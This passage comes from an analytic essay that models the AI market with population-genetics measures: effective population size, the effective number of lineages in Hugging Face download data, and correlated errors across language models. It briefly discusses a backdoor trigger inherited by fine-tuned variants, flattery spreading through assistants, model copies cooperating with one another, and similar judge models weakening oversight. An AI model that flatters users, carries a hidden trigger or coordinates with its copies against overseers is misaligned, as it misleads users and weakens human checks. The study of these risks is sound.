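With a power of 0.5, which favors rare versions, Ne also dropped and then recovered, but the recovery was less complete when people invented new versions more often, because each invention starts out rare and so draws many imitators. This rule produced more diversity than random copying despite the lower Ne, so a small effective size doesn't always mean a uniform population. Weaker biases in either direction hardly affected Ne.

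The researchers then restricted people to copying their direct neighbors in a network. If the links were random, Ne stayed at the census size regardless of the number of links. Networks with hubs, in which well-connected members attract still more links, had a much lower Ne and less diversity. In the most extreme version, everyone learns from a few central people. Fine-tuners who start from whichever model already has the most downloads would create a network with hubs.

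In small-world networks, where people mostly copy those close by, Ne tended to be higher than the census size. For example, if 1,000 people in a ring each copy one of their eight nearest neighbors at random, nobody can have more than eight imitators. This limits the variance in the number of imitators per person to 0.875 and raises Ne to about 1,140. A market in which firms copy only the partners they work with could drift slightly more slowly than its size suggests, though hubs seem more likely among AI models.

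### When a single effective size exists

An inbreeding size can be calculated for almost any population, even one that does not otherwise behave like a Wright–Fisher population. In *On the Meaning and Existence of an Effective Population Size*, Sjödin, Kaj and colleagues (2005) therefore propose that a population has a meaningful effective size only if its family tree looks like Kingman's coalescent sped up or slowed down by a constant factor. If it does, all the calculations for the simple Wright–Fisher model apply to it, and genetic data from the two would look the same.

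A population can lack a single effective size if its circumstances change about as fast as its lines of descent coalesce, or meet in common ancestors. The rate of coalescence then keeps changing, so no constant factor can correct for it. Much faster changes average out, while much slower ones have no effect before the lines meet. In the slower case, the present size can be used.

Sjödin and colleagues simulated a population that switches at random between 1,000 and 10,000 members to find out how wide the gap must be. They tried switching probabilities from 1 down to one in a million per generation, with 10,000 runs each, and computed a statistic that stays close to zero if the simple model holds. It departed from zero when the probability was between roughly 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. They conclude that an effective size is a safe assumption if the chance of a change in population size and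 the chance of coalescence differ by a factor of ten or more. For groups that exchange members, the exchange has to be faster than coalescence.

By this standard, base models probably have no single long-run effective size. If there are five base models, replaced yearly, two lineages take about five years to trace back to a common ancestor. Any important change that happens more often than once in 50 years but less often than every six months then rules out a single effective size. The number of serious developers and how they build on one another's models have surely changed within the past five years. An effective size for one release is still well defined, but it should not be projected over decades.

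Among 10,000 agents that copy habits from one another's notes every hour, two lines of descent traced backward take about 14 months to meet at a common source. Differences between day and night average out over that time, but the effects of introducing a new underlying model every six months do not.

*Extensions of the coalescent effective population size* (Wakeley and Sargsyan, 2009) proposes relaxing the test. It suggests tying the effective size to the amount of variation expected from mutation, which makes it easier to compare models and relate them to data. It also drops the requirement that Ne grow in proportion to N, which excludes some cases of one-to-many transmission. Suppose the number of role models grows with the square root of the population, so that 10,000 people have 100 and a million people have 1,000. The tree still has Kingman's shape when the population is large, and Ne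 equals the number of role models, but no constant c converts N into Ne.

Their third point is that genetic data may not be enough to reject Kingman's tree even where no coalescent effective size exists mathematically. A record of a few dozen AI models is much thinner than most genetic data, so a good fit to that tree would be weak evidence that a single Ne applies. A population can also lack a coalescent effective size for reasons other than changing circumstances. If one parent sometimes founds a large part of the next generation, many lines of descent merge at once, and Sagitov and Jagers note that an inbreeding effective size may then exist without a coalescent one.

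### Choosing a definition

| Effective size | Question it answers | Value in a Wright–Fisher population |
|---|---|---|
| Inbreeding | How likely are two members to share a parent? | 1/N |
| Variance | How far does chance move a trait's share in one generation? | typically √(x(1 − x)/N) |
| Eigenvalue | How fast does variation disappear in the long run? | by a fraction 1/N per generation |
| Coalescent | How far back do lines of descent meet? | N generations for two lines, on average |

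The variance effective size is the right one for judging whether chance could explain a jump in flattery at the last release. The inbreeding size is for estimating the risk that two assistants have inherited the same flaw, the eigenvalue size for estimating how long several versions of a habit will coexist, and the coalescent size for reconstructing the past from a family tree. If the number of models is steady and the copying rule does not change, (N − 1)/v is adequate for all of these uses except reconstruction from a very small population.

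Waples recommends the inbreeding size for most practical work in conservation. It refers to the same parents as the census count, and it depends less on when someone counts the offspring. Suppose developers make 1,000 trial copies of ten models, picking a parent at random each time, and later keep ten of the copies at random. The inbreeding size is 10 at either stage. The variance size is 1,000 among the trial copies and 10 among the survivors, so someone who counted only the trial copies would conclude that there was almost no drift. For traits that spread through released models, researchers should count the copies after developers have decided what to release.

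None of these replaces the census size. Mergeay (2024), in *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*, argues that neither the census size nor the effective size is enough on its own to predict how a population evolves. For example, a neutral newcomer's chance of taking over depends on the census size, so among the ten assistants it is 1/10, not 1/2.8. The smaller effective size only makes the newcomer take over or disappear sooner.

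## Measuring how many lineages are in use

The five base models behind the million assistants probably don't have equal numbers of users. If nine assistants in ten run on one of them, the market is closer to having one lineage than five. The *effective number of lineages* allows for this. It is the number of equally popular lineages that would give the same chance of two randomly chosen assistants belonging to the same lineage. To calculate it from records:

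1. List the models in use and the parent that each one declares.
2. Follow the parents back to a model that has none, which is the root.
3. Credit every model's use to its root.
4. Divide each root's total by the total for the whole market to get its share.
5. Square the shares, add them up and divide one by the result.

Suppose the five base models have shares of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, counting their descendants. The squares of these shares add up to 0.325, which is the chance that two random assistants belong to the same lineage. The effective number of lineages is 1/0.325, or about 3.1. Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration, so 1 divided by a published index gives the effective number.

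Steps 2 and 3, known as *root attribution*, can change the effective number a lot. For example, 200 equally popular variants of one base model give an effective number of 200 if counted separately, but one if credited to that base model.

### Why this is not an effective population size

The effective number of lineages and the inbreeding effective size are both one divided by a probability. The inbreeding effective size uses the probability of sharing a parent one generation back, while the effective number of lineages uses the probability of sharing a root any number of generations back and has no unit of time.

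The ten firms that copied one another's assistants show how the effective number of lineages differs from the inbreeding size. If each of the ten original assistants counts as a lineage, the shares after one release are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The effective number of lineages is then 2.4, close to the inbreeding size of 2.8. After five such releases, the inbreeding size is still 2.8, but the effective number of lineages has fallen to about 1.1.

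The effective number of lineages in use and the effective population size can also differ greatly from the start. If every model leaves exactly one successor, there is no drift, but five equally popular models still give an effective number of only five. A low effective number means that a flaw in one base model would reach many users, but it doesn't measure how fast chance will change the mix of models.

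### Family trees on Hugging Face

Most of the public records come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the descriptions of all 1.86 million models on the site. A description can include a tag that names the model's parent, and linking these tags produces family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen children had children of their own. In the largest families, some models are nearly 40 generations from the root.

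A model made by merging two others can have two roots, in which case its use can be split between them. Laufer and colleagues found that merging is considerably rarer than other ways of making a variant, so most models can be attributed to a single root.

Their counts can be used to make a rough estimate of the inbreeding size for real models. They found 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, and about 120 million pairs of siblings. Since 191,072 children form 18.3 billion pairs, two children picked at random share a parent about one time in 152, which gives an inbreeding size of about 152. This is far smaller than the number of models. The estimate pools several years and every type of model, so it does not describe any particular release.

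Laufer and colleagues then compared the wording of the descriptions to see how closely relatives resemble each other. Members of a family were more alike than random pairs, as expected. More surprisingly, siblings were more alike than parent and child. If each fine-tuner changed a few features at random, a child would differ from its parent by one set of changes and from its sibling by two. Fine-tuners must therefore tend to change the same things in the same direction. Many drop a model's other languages and list only English, for instance. (The paper calls these one-way changes "drifts", which is nearly the opposite of what drift means in population genetics.)

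The comparison covers descriptions, not weights or behavior. Software writes some of the text, which could make siblings look more alike than they are. About 30% of derived models have documentation that contains a phrase such as "automatically generated". I still expect some of the pattern to be real, because fine-tuners serve many of the same customers. For such traits, the number of roots is a poor measure of variety, since five separate lineages can all become English-only.

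### Weighting by downloads

The shares need to reflect use, because a tree with 10,000 variants that nobody uses should count for little. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal logs, which cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and leaves out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For some analyses, it credits a variant's downloads to its base model and that model's developer.

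They found concentration was highest at the beginning, when Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. In 2021 the index was around 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries, which converts to 3.3 developers and 1.7 countries. (The paper lists these values in the opposite order, but the United States alone had over 60% of downloads, so the index for countries must have been at least 0.36.) Concentration fell after the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022 and thousands of hobbyists began to adapt it. It rose again in 2025 as downloads of two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, increased.

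In the most recent year, August 2024 to August 2025, the squared download shares of the ten largest developers add up to 0.046. The other developers have 46.6% of downloads between them, but none has more than 2.2%, so their squared shares add at most 0.010. The effective number of developers, which is the inverse of the total, is therefore between 18 and 22.

That is too high for a count of lineages, because the list assigns downloads to whoever uploaded the file. The largest entry, lmstudio-community, has 16.4% of downloads and repackages other developers' models to run more efficiently. If all of those downloads belonged to Qwen, the effective number would fall to between 14 and 16. Several smaller entries are also repackagers or fine-tuners, and tracing their models back to the original base models would probably lower the number further.

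The same calculation for all downloads since 2020 gives between 31 and 53 developers, more than in 2021 or in the latest year. Pooling years with different leaders makes the market look more diverse than it was in either year. Shares should come from a period short enough that the leaders don't change.

### Three measures of use, three answers

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models, leaving out image generators and the small classifiers that dominate download counts. They measured use by downloads, by the number of new derivatives, and by the amount of text that models process through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. The OpenRouter data cover only the ten most used open models each month. The last column below is calculated from the shares they report, with a range where the smaller shares are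 unknown.

| Measure of use | Period | Largest shares | Effective number of model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives | February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Meta's Llama 11% | 2.0 |
| Downloads since November 2023 | to March 2026 | Qwen 46%, Llama 23% | about 3.5 |
| Text processed on OpenRouter | June 2025 | DeepSeek 76% | 1.6–1.7 |
| Text processed on OpenRouter | January 2026 | DeepSeek 31%, Xiaomi 27% | 3.8–5.9 |

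The download row uses their total of 2.04 billion. Elsewhere they give a total of over 3 billion, which would put the effective number between about 5 and 8.

Lambert and Brand argue that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. This looks right for the broad shift from American to Chinese models, which appears in every measure. It is less convincing for individual families, because Qwen leads on downloads and derivatives while DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter. Xiaomi's share of the text on OpenRouter rose from nothing to 27% within about two months of the release of one model, without a matching rise in downloads. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter data but decided against it because they judged its users and models unrepresentative.

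The right measure depends on the question. The amount of text processed is the closest of the three to a count of running assistants, so it suits questions about how many users a flaw would reach. The number of new derivatives is closer to a measure of reproduction and shows which lineages future variants will come from. Because 69% of new derivatives descend from Qwen, the next generation of open variants may be less diverse than the models people use now.

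Hugging Face's summer 2026 report supports the same conclusion. According to Constellation Research, it counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, and 82,506 for Google. Those three developers alone would give an effective number of 2.6. The third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models, many of them Qwen's, so these counts also don't trace every derivative back to its original model. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count.

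The effective number of repositories (the pages that hold individual models) can be large even when a small percentage of them receives nearly all downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a secondhand summary of the same report, says that 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads. But 1.5% of two million repositories is 30,000, and if those were equally popular, the effective number would be about 30,000. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives a more informative figure, that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads. This caps the effective number of repositories at about 800, and the actual value must be lower because the 200 are not equally popular. Neither figure attributes repositories to their root models, so the number of lineages would be smaller still.

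### Closed models decide the total

Everything above concerns models that anyone can download. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models, which only their developers can distribute, account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If that is right, the detailed data on open models barely affect the effective number of lineages for the market as a whole.

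Let c be the sum of squared shares among closed lineages, and o the same sum among open ones. If closed lineages hold 80% of the market and open ones 20%, the sum for the whole market is 0.8² × c + 0.2² × o, or 0.64c + 0.04o. If there are three equally popular closed lineages, c is 1/3 and the effective number for the whole market is between 3.9 and 4.7, whether the open fifth consists of one lineage or thousands. With a single closed lineage, the effective number would be at most 1.6, and with ten equally popular ones it would be at least 9.6.

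An estimate for all AI assistants needs the shares of the main closed models, which have no public download records. Customers also can't inspect a closed model's weights, so they may not know whether a new version started from the previous one or from scratch. Until developers publish this information, I think it is better to report a range of plausible shares for closed models than to present a figure for open models as if it covered the whole market.

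### Missing parents

Root attribution only works if people declare where their models came from. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face have a declared parent. Some of the rest are real base models, but a variant with no declared parent is also counted as one, which inflates the number of lineages.

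If only 30% of the downloads in each lineage can be traced, and the rest appear to come from thousands of tiny separate lineages, each squared share shrinks to 9% of its true value and the effective number comes out at about eleven times its true value. Weighting by use makes the problem more manageable, because a few thousand popular models matter far more than the others. Longpre and colleagues paid annotators to check the origins of 2,875 models that together had about half of all downloads.

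Some parent models have also been deleted, including 1,612 of the 33,870 source models that Horwitz and colleagues identified. One was a version of Stable Diffusion that was still listed as the parent of 3,038 other models. Because those models all listed the same missing parent, the researchers could put a placeholder for it in the tree.

Where there is no name to go on, the weights can help. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so relatives remain close together. The method that Horwitz and colleagues propose works roughly as follows:

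1. Measure the distance between the weights of every pair of models, using a small sample of the weights.
2. Group models that are close together into families.
3. Sort each family by upload date, since a parent almost always appears before its children.
4. Treat exact duplicates and compressed versions as having no children, which is true of over 99% of compressed models.
5. Link each remaining model to a close neighbor that somebody uploaded earlier, with extra rules for telling a series of saved versions from a set of siblings.

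In three families with known trees, the method found the right parent for 79%, 80% and 85% of models, while the best rival method was right for between 25% and 51%. It may be more useful for counting lineages than these results suggest, because a model linked to the wrong parent in the right family still has the right root. Putting a model in the wrong family would be a more serious mistake, but a test inside three known families can't measure how often that happens. The method also needs the weights, so it doesn't help with closed models.

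### Downloads are not assistants

Some downloads involve no user. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests repeatedly download an old model called OPT-125M. Such traffic inflates the counts for small, old models. To reduce this effect, they count a download only if the model is less than a year old. This rule also leaves out people who still use older models, and a company that has built a product on one may keep it for years.

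Other uses leave almost no trace in download counts. Lambert and Brand note that a large deployment can appear as a single download if its operator saves the model and never fetches it again, and that cloud services may also keep their own copies. A single download could therefore represent 10,000 running assistants. Download counts can also overstate use, since one testing program could download a model 10,000 times. Daily limits per user reduce some of this overcounting but don't correct the undercounting.

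There is no obvious correction, so it seems sensible to calculate the effective number with two or more measures of use and check whether the conclusion holds. In the ATOM data, all the measures give a single-digit number of families, but which family is largest depends on the measure.

### Which models belong together

Even with perfect records, researchers must choose where a lineage begins. Laufer and colleagues treat each size of Qwen1.5 as its own family, because the version with 0.5 billion weights is not a copy of the one with 1.8 billion. Lambert and Brand group all Qwen models into one family. Both choices are reasonable, but they give very different results. If Qwen's 69% of new derivatives were divided equally among six separately trained sizes, the effective number would rise from 2 to about 10.

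What counts as a lineage depends on the trait, as does the choice of individual. A backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) inserted into the weights of one size would pass only to variants of that size, so each size is a separate lineage. If the flattery comes from training data that Alibaba used for all sizes, it is better to count developers. In Longpre and colleagues' lists for the most recent year, the effective number is between 110 and 460 for individual repositories, but between 18 and 22 for the accounts that uploaded them.

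### Do more models help?

A higher effective number is not automatically better. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, looked for the best number of models in a setting where models train on one another's output. Repeated training of this kind tends to make a model's text narrower and less accurate. They made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and then:

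1. Divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among the copies and trained each copy on its part.
2. Had every copy generate new text.
3. Pooled and shuffled the generated text, then divided it among the copies for the next round of training.
4. Repeated the process for ten rounds, testing the copies on real Wikipedia text each time.

A single model did best for the first two or three rounds and then deteriorated quickly. Four models did best on average over ten rounds. With larger models, the best number of models over ten rounds rose to sixteen. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round barely changed the best number.

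It isn't entirely clear how much of this is due to diversity. Sixteen models each get a sixteenth of the text, so adding models also reduces the training each one gets. Hodel and West say that less training per model can itself help once the generated text is poor, though their follow-up analyses suggest that this does not explain the whole effect. All the models in each main experiment also started as copies of one pretrained model, so by the definition used here, the experiment compared numbers of variants within a single lineage.

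They measure diversity with a *Hill number*, one of a family of effective numbers that ecologists use to measure species diversity. Their formula is exp(−Σ w ln w), where w is each model's share, and it gives rare models more weight than one over the sum of squared shares does. The choice made no difference in their experiments, because all the models had equal shares, and both formulas then give the number of models. It could matter in a real market. If one lineage has 85% of users and fifteen others have 1% each, their formula gives 2.3 and one over the sum of squared shares gives 1.4.

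## Allowing for copies that act alike

A lineage with half a million running assistants is not half a million separate actors. Its assistants may answer the same question the same way, which reduces what anyone learns from asking many of them. Their developer may update them all on the same day, which adds random variation that does not shrink as the number of copies grows. They may also deal with one another, as when two companies' purchasing agents run on one model, and this changes which behaviors are advantageous.

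### Ten thousand copies, ten opinions

Suppose a company asks n instances to estimate the cost of a project and averages their answers. Measure the errors in units that give each one a variance of 1, and let c be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[n + n(n − 1)c] / n² = [1 + (n − 1)c] / n

The average of m independent answers would have a variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal gives

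m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Survey statisticians use this formula when they interview several people from the same household or neighborhood. With 10,000 instances and a correlation of 0.1, m is 10,000/1,000.9, or about 10. Increasing the number of instances to a million makes almost no difference, because m cannot exceed 1/c, which is 10 here.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents each model's tendency to err as √c × U + √(1 − c) × ξ, where U is a random number common to all the models and ξ is a separate one for each. Averaging many models cancels the ξ's but not U.

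The number m differs from an effective population size because its formula does not include parents or offspring. Two hundred nearly identical variants that leave one successor each do not drift, although m may be little more than 1. If the 200 make unrelated errors but a developer builds every successor from the same one, m is 200 and Ne is 1. The value of m also depends on the questions, because the same instances could agree closely about arithmetic and hardly at all about poetry.

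### Thirty answers from one model

Instances of one model don't give identical answers, because they normally choose each word partly at random. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much independence this randomness adds. They gave 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that one can only estimate, and collected 2.51 million answers from teams of 2 to 30 instances. They then split each error into the model's average error on that question and that answer's deviation from the average.

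The deviations were almost uncorrelated between teammates (from −0.01 to 0.03), so the random choice of words acts as independent noise, but there was little of it. The model's average error, which all its instances share, accounted for a median of 91% of the variance across questions. Thirty instances were therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single instance. Making the word choice more random changed the teams' error by at most about 1%.

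Selection cannot act on this noise within a model. If one instance happens to produce a very good estimate and the company makes a thousand copies of it, the copies have the same weights and the same spread of answers as before. The lucky answer becomes heritable only if it ends up in an agent's notes or a successor's training data. Luck can still influence which of two different models a customer keeps, which contributes to drift between models.

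### An update that reaches every copy

Suppose now that every flattering assistant runs on one base model, and that the model has a share p of the market. Its developer sends an update to all of them at once. The update has nothing to do with flattery, but it makes the assistants better or worse than their rivals, and customers respond. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, gives the resulting change in share as

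Δp = p(1 − p)s

where s is the difference in average success between carriers and non-carriers, divided by the average success of the whole population. If s is zero on average and has a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the change is

p²(1 − p)²σ²

With independent copying, the variance is p(1 − p)/N. Only this one contains N.

The table shows the typical change, in percentage points, if each update sets s to +0.1 or −0.1 with equal odds. The last column gives the size of the Wright–Fisher population that would change as much as a million assistants do when both kinds of chance are present.

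| Share of the market | Independent copying, N = 10,000 | Independent copying, N = 1,000,000 | Shared update | Matching population for a million assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 400 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 1,110 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 91,000 |

Multiplying the number of assistants by 100 makes the independent noise ten times smaller but doesn't change the shared noise. No single N can represent both. An N of 400 is right for a lineage with half the market, but for a lineage with 0.1% it gives movements about fifteen times too large.

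*Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* combines both kinds of chance in one expression, p(1 − p)[1 + βp(1 − p)]. For copies with one parent each, β is Nσ², and the shared part is larger when βp(1 − p) is above 1. With a million assistants and a σ of 0.1, that happens once a lineage has about 0.01% of the market. Whether a newcomer with a handful of users survives at first is therefore mostly independent luck, while an established lineage grows or shrinks mostly because of its updates.

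The same imbalance appears in the number of copies. *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment* (2017) describes independent fluctuations in a population of n as proportional to √n and environmental ones as proportional to n. For a lineage of a million copies, √n is a thousand, while an event that reduces every copy's expected successors by 1% removes ten thousand successors.

Frank also connects this to the sample-size formula. When a lineage has many copies, the variance of its average success is about the variance for a single copy multiplied by the correlation between copies. So the correlation correction does matter for evolution if c is the correlation in how many successors the copies leave, rather than in their answers. If that c is 0.1, the average success of a lineage with 10,000 instances varies about as much as that of a lineage with ten independent ones.

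The shock changes the share of carriers only if it affects carriers and non-carriers unequally. If customers have written flattery into their system prompts, and such prompts are equally common on every base model, one developer's update doesn't change the share of flatterers. If the update instead removes the flattery itself, the share immediately drops by the lineage's whole contribution, and neither variance formula describes that drop.

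Shared shocks also give the smaller lineage an advantage on average. Suppose two lineages each either grow by half or shrink by half at an update, independently of each other. A lineage that starts with 10% of the market will have 12.1% on average afterward. The smaller lineage gains because growth in the larger one also raises the market average, which limits the larger one's gain in share. Frank notes that this advantage does not preserve both lineages, and large fluctuations eventually bring one of them to fixation or very near it.

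Ignoring shared shocks can produce contradictory estimates of Ne from one population. According to *The Impact of Environmental Fluctuations on Evolutionary Fitness Functions* (2015), an estimate based on how fast types go extinct can be orders of magnitude below the census size, because it treats all the randomness as an effect of small numbers. An estimate based on sampling noise alone would not change. For AI systems, release records could in principle separate shared shocks from sampling noise. Under independent copying, a trait at 50% moves five times as far as a trait at 1%, and under shared shocks it moves 25 times as far, the square of the first ratio. *Allele frequency divergence reveals ubiquitous influence of positive selection in Drosophila* uses the same squared relationship to detect selection in fruit flies, although in that case selection varies between genes and not over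 time. Flies have thousands of genes to compare, but an AI market has only a few release cycles and a short list of traits.

### Copies that deal with each other

Consider a game in which a player can pay a cost k to give the other player a larger benefit b. Let a be the fraction of an assistant's games that match it with its own copies on purpose. It plays the rest against random members of the market, of whom a share p cooperate. The average payoffs are

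cooperator: ab + (1 − a)pb − k

defector: (1 − a)pb

The difference is ab − k, so cooperators do better if a is greater than k/b. If the cost is 1 and the benefit 3, they need to play more than a third of their games against copies of themselves. Biologists call this pairing of like with like *assortment*. A company whose purchasing, warehouse and billing agents all run on one model could easily exceed a third.

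A large market share does not have the same effect. If a lineage has half the market and matching is random, its copies meet each other in half their games, but its rivals also meet those copies in half of theirs. If everyone defects at first and then the whole lineage switches to cooperating, its copies earn 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 per game, while its rivals earn 1.5. A developer who cared only about its own customers' results would prefer the switch, but the lineage would still lose share in a market where the assistants that do best are copied.

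Assortment changes the payoff gap, and therefore selection, but it does not change Ne, which counts separate copying decisions. If assortment turns a cooperator's 10% disadvantage into a 10% advantage in a Moran population of 1,000, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over rises from practically zero to 0.091, while N stays at 1,000.

Language models may also cooperate with their copies because they reason that a similar player will choose as they do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their opponent was, from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, having switched completely somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven games out of ten, and went back to defecting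 at higher levels. GPT-4o mixed the two moves at every level.

Kundu and colleagues model a player who expects the opponent to match any change of plan with some probability. In the game above, this player gains by cooperating if that probability exceeds k/b, the same threshold as for assortment. For exact copies the probability is 1, and they prove that exact copies must play whatever is best for everyone when all play alike. The experiment is weaker evidence about real copies, because each cooperation rate is based on ten answers, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

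### Do different developers' models make the same mistakes?

Those nine models clearly differ in strategy. On questions with right answers, models from different developers are much more alike.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, the two matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. Random picking is a low baseline, since some wrong answers would tempt anybody. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 7 percentage points and sharing a network design by 8, so most of the excess also appears between models that share neither. More accurate models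 also chose the same wrong answer more often.

They also simulated twenty firms hiring for the same job. Each firm chose one of the available models at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have gotten none, and five or six firms with unrelated rankings would have left out about 20%. Some of these rejections are not failures, because weak applicants should rank low everywhere.

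Two models that are right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by luck alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore use the formula

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" uses a version of this measure that also treats two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. On the multiple-choice tests it used,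 more accurate models were more similar, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the sample-size formula directly. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. The correlation would have been 0.06 if the models had shared nothing but the difficulty of the items for people. The three most similar pairs of models all came from different developers. The correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same developer than for the rest, but there were only two such pairs. Ten human judges were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on this and two similar tasks.

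In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified software, and their answers had a correlation of about 0.52. Unlike the error correlation, this figure also counts agreement on correct answers.

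| Task | Source | Correlation between different models | Most independent opinions that any number of such models could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging pairs of sentences | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Classifying software | *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Estimating quantities | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Forecasting | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.3 |

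When models make similar errors, a vote among them can do worse than the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98%.

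### A river, four times out of five

The evidence is weaker for questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, sampled 50 responses per model to each request, and scored how similar the responses were by comparing numerical representations of the text. For the 25 models they report in detail, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

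Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will always resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests. Pairs of answers that responded to one request with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a request does not fully explain their similarity. Without a set of human answers to the same requests, nobody can tell how unusual the remaining similarity is.

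Counting ideas avoids the problem of scoring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from three developers for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. The figure was 90% in responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and they could reliably increase variety by changing the prompt.

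Different developers' models are therefore not independent in behavior, at least on test questions. They may have learned from the same text or from one another's output, and flaws in the tests could add to the resemblance. These models are still less alike than copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different ones. In the earlier market of five unequal lineages, two random assistants belong to the same lineage with probability 0.325, so the average correlation between their errors would be 0.325 × 0.91 + 0.675 × 0.59, or 0.69. The million assistants would then count as 1/0.69, or about 1.4, independent opinions. They would count as about 3.4 if errors in different lineages were uncorrelated.

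The five lineages still count as five for copying and updates. A bad update from one developer does not reach the other four, however similar their models' answers are, and each developer decides separately what to build on. These correlations also can't be applied to flattery, which none of the studies measured. Testing this would require giving the same prompts to models from all five lineages and correlating how much they flatter.

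## Allowing for traits inherited as a package

A firm that adopts a model for its coding skill also gets the model's way of bargaining with suppliers, and every variant made from that model starts with both. Biologists call this *asexual inheritance*. In sexual species, *recombination* mixes the genes of two parents, which lets a useful gene spread without the genes that first accompanied it. *How does adaptation sweep through the genome?* points out that without recombination the entire genome counts as linked.

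Copy numbers from a single release can hide the effect of this linkage. Suppose 1% of models have a coding skill that makes them 10% more likely than the rest to be copied. The inequality is so small (c² is 0.0001) that the formula for a lottery with unequal odds, N/(1 + c²), gives an Ne practically equal to N. But these models' descendants inherit the skill and the same advantage. After about 48 releases they make up half the population, and after 96 they make up 99%. Any bargaining habit that the first models with the skill happened to share has spread with them.

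### When harmful changes build up

*Background selection* is the loss of neutral variation that occurs when selection removes harmful mutations from the same genome. Let U be the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring, and let s be the fraction by which each one reduces its carrier's expected number of offspring. The effect on Ne follows in four steps:

1. Mutation adds U harmful mutations to the average individual in each generation.
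2. Selection removes s times the variance in the number of mutations per individual.
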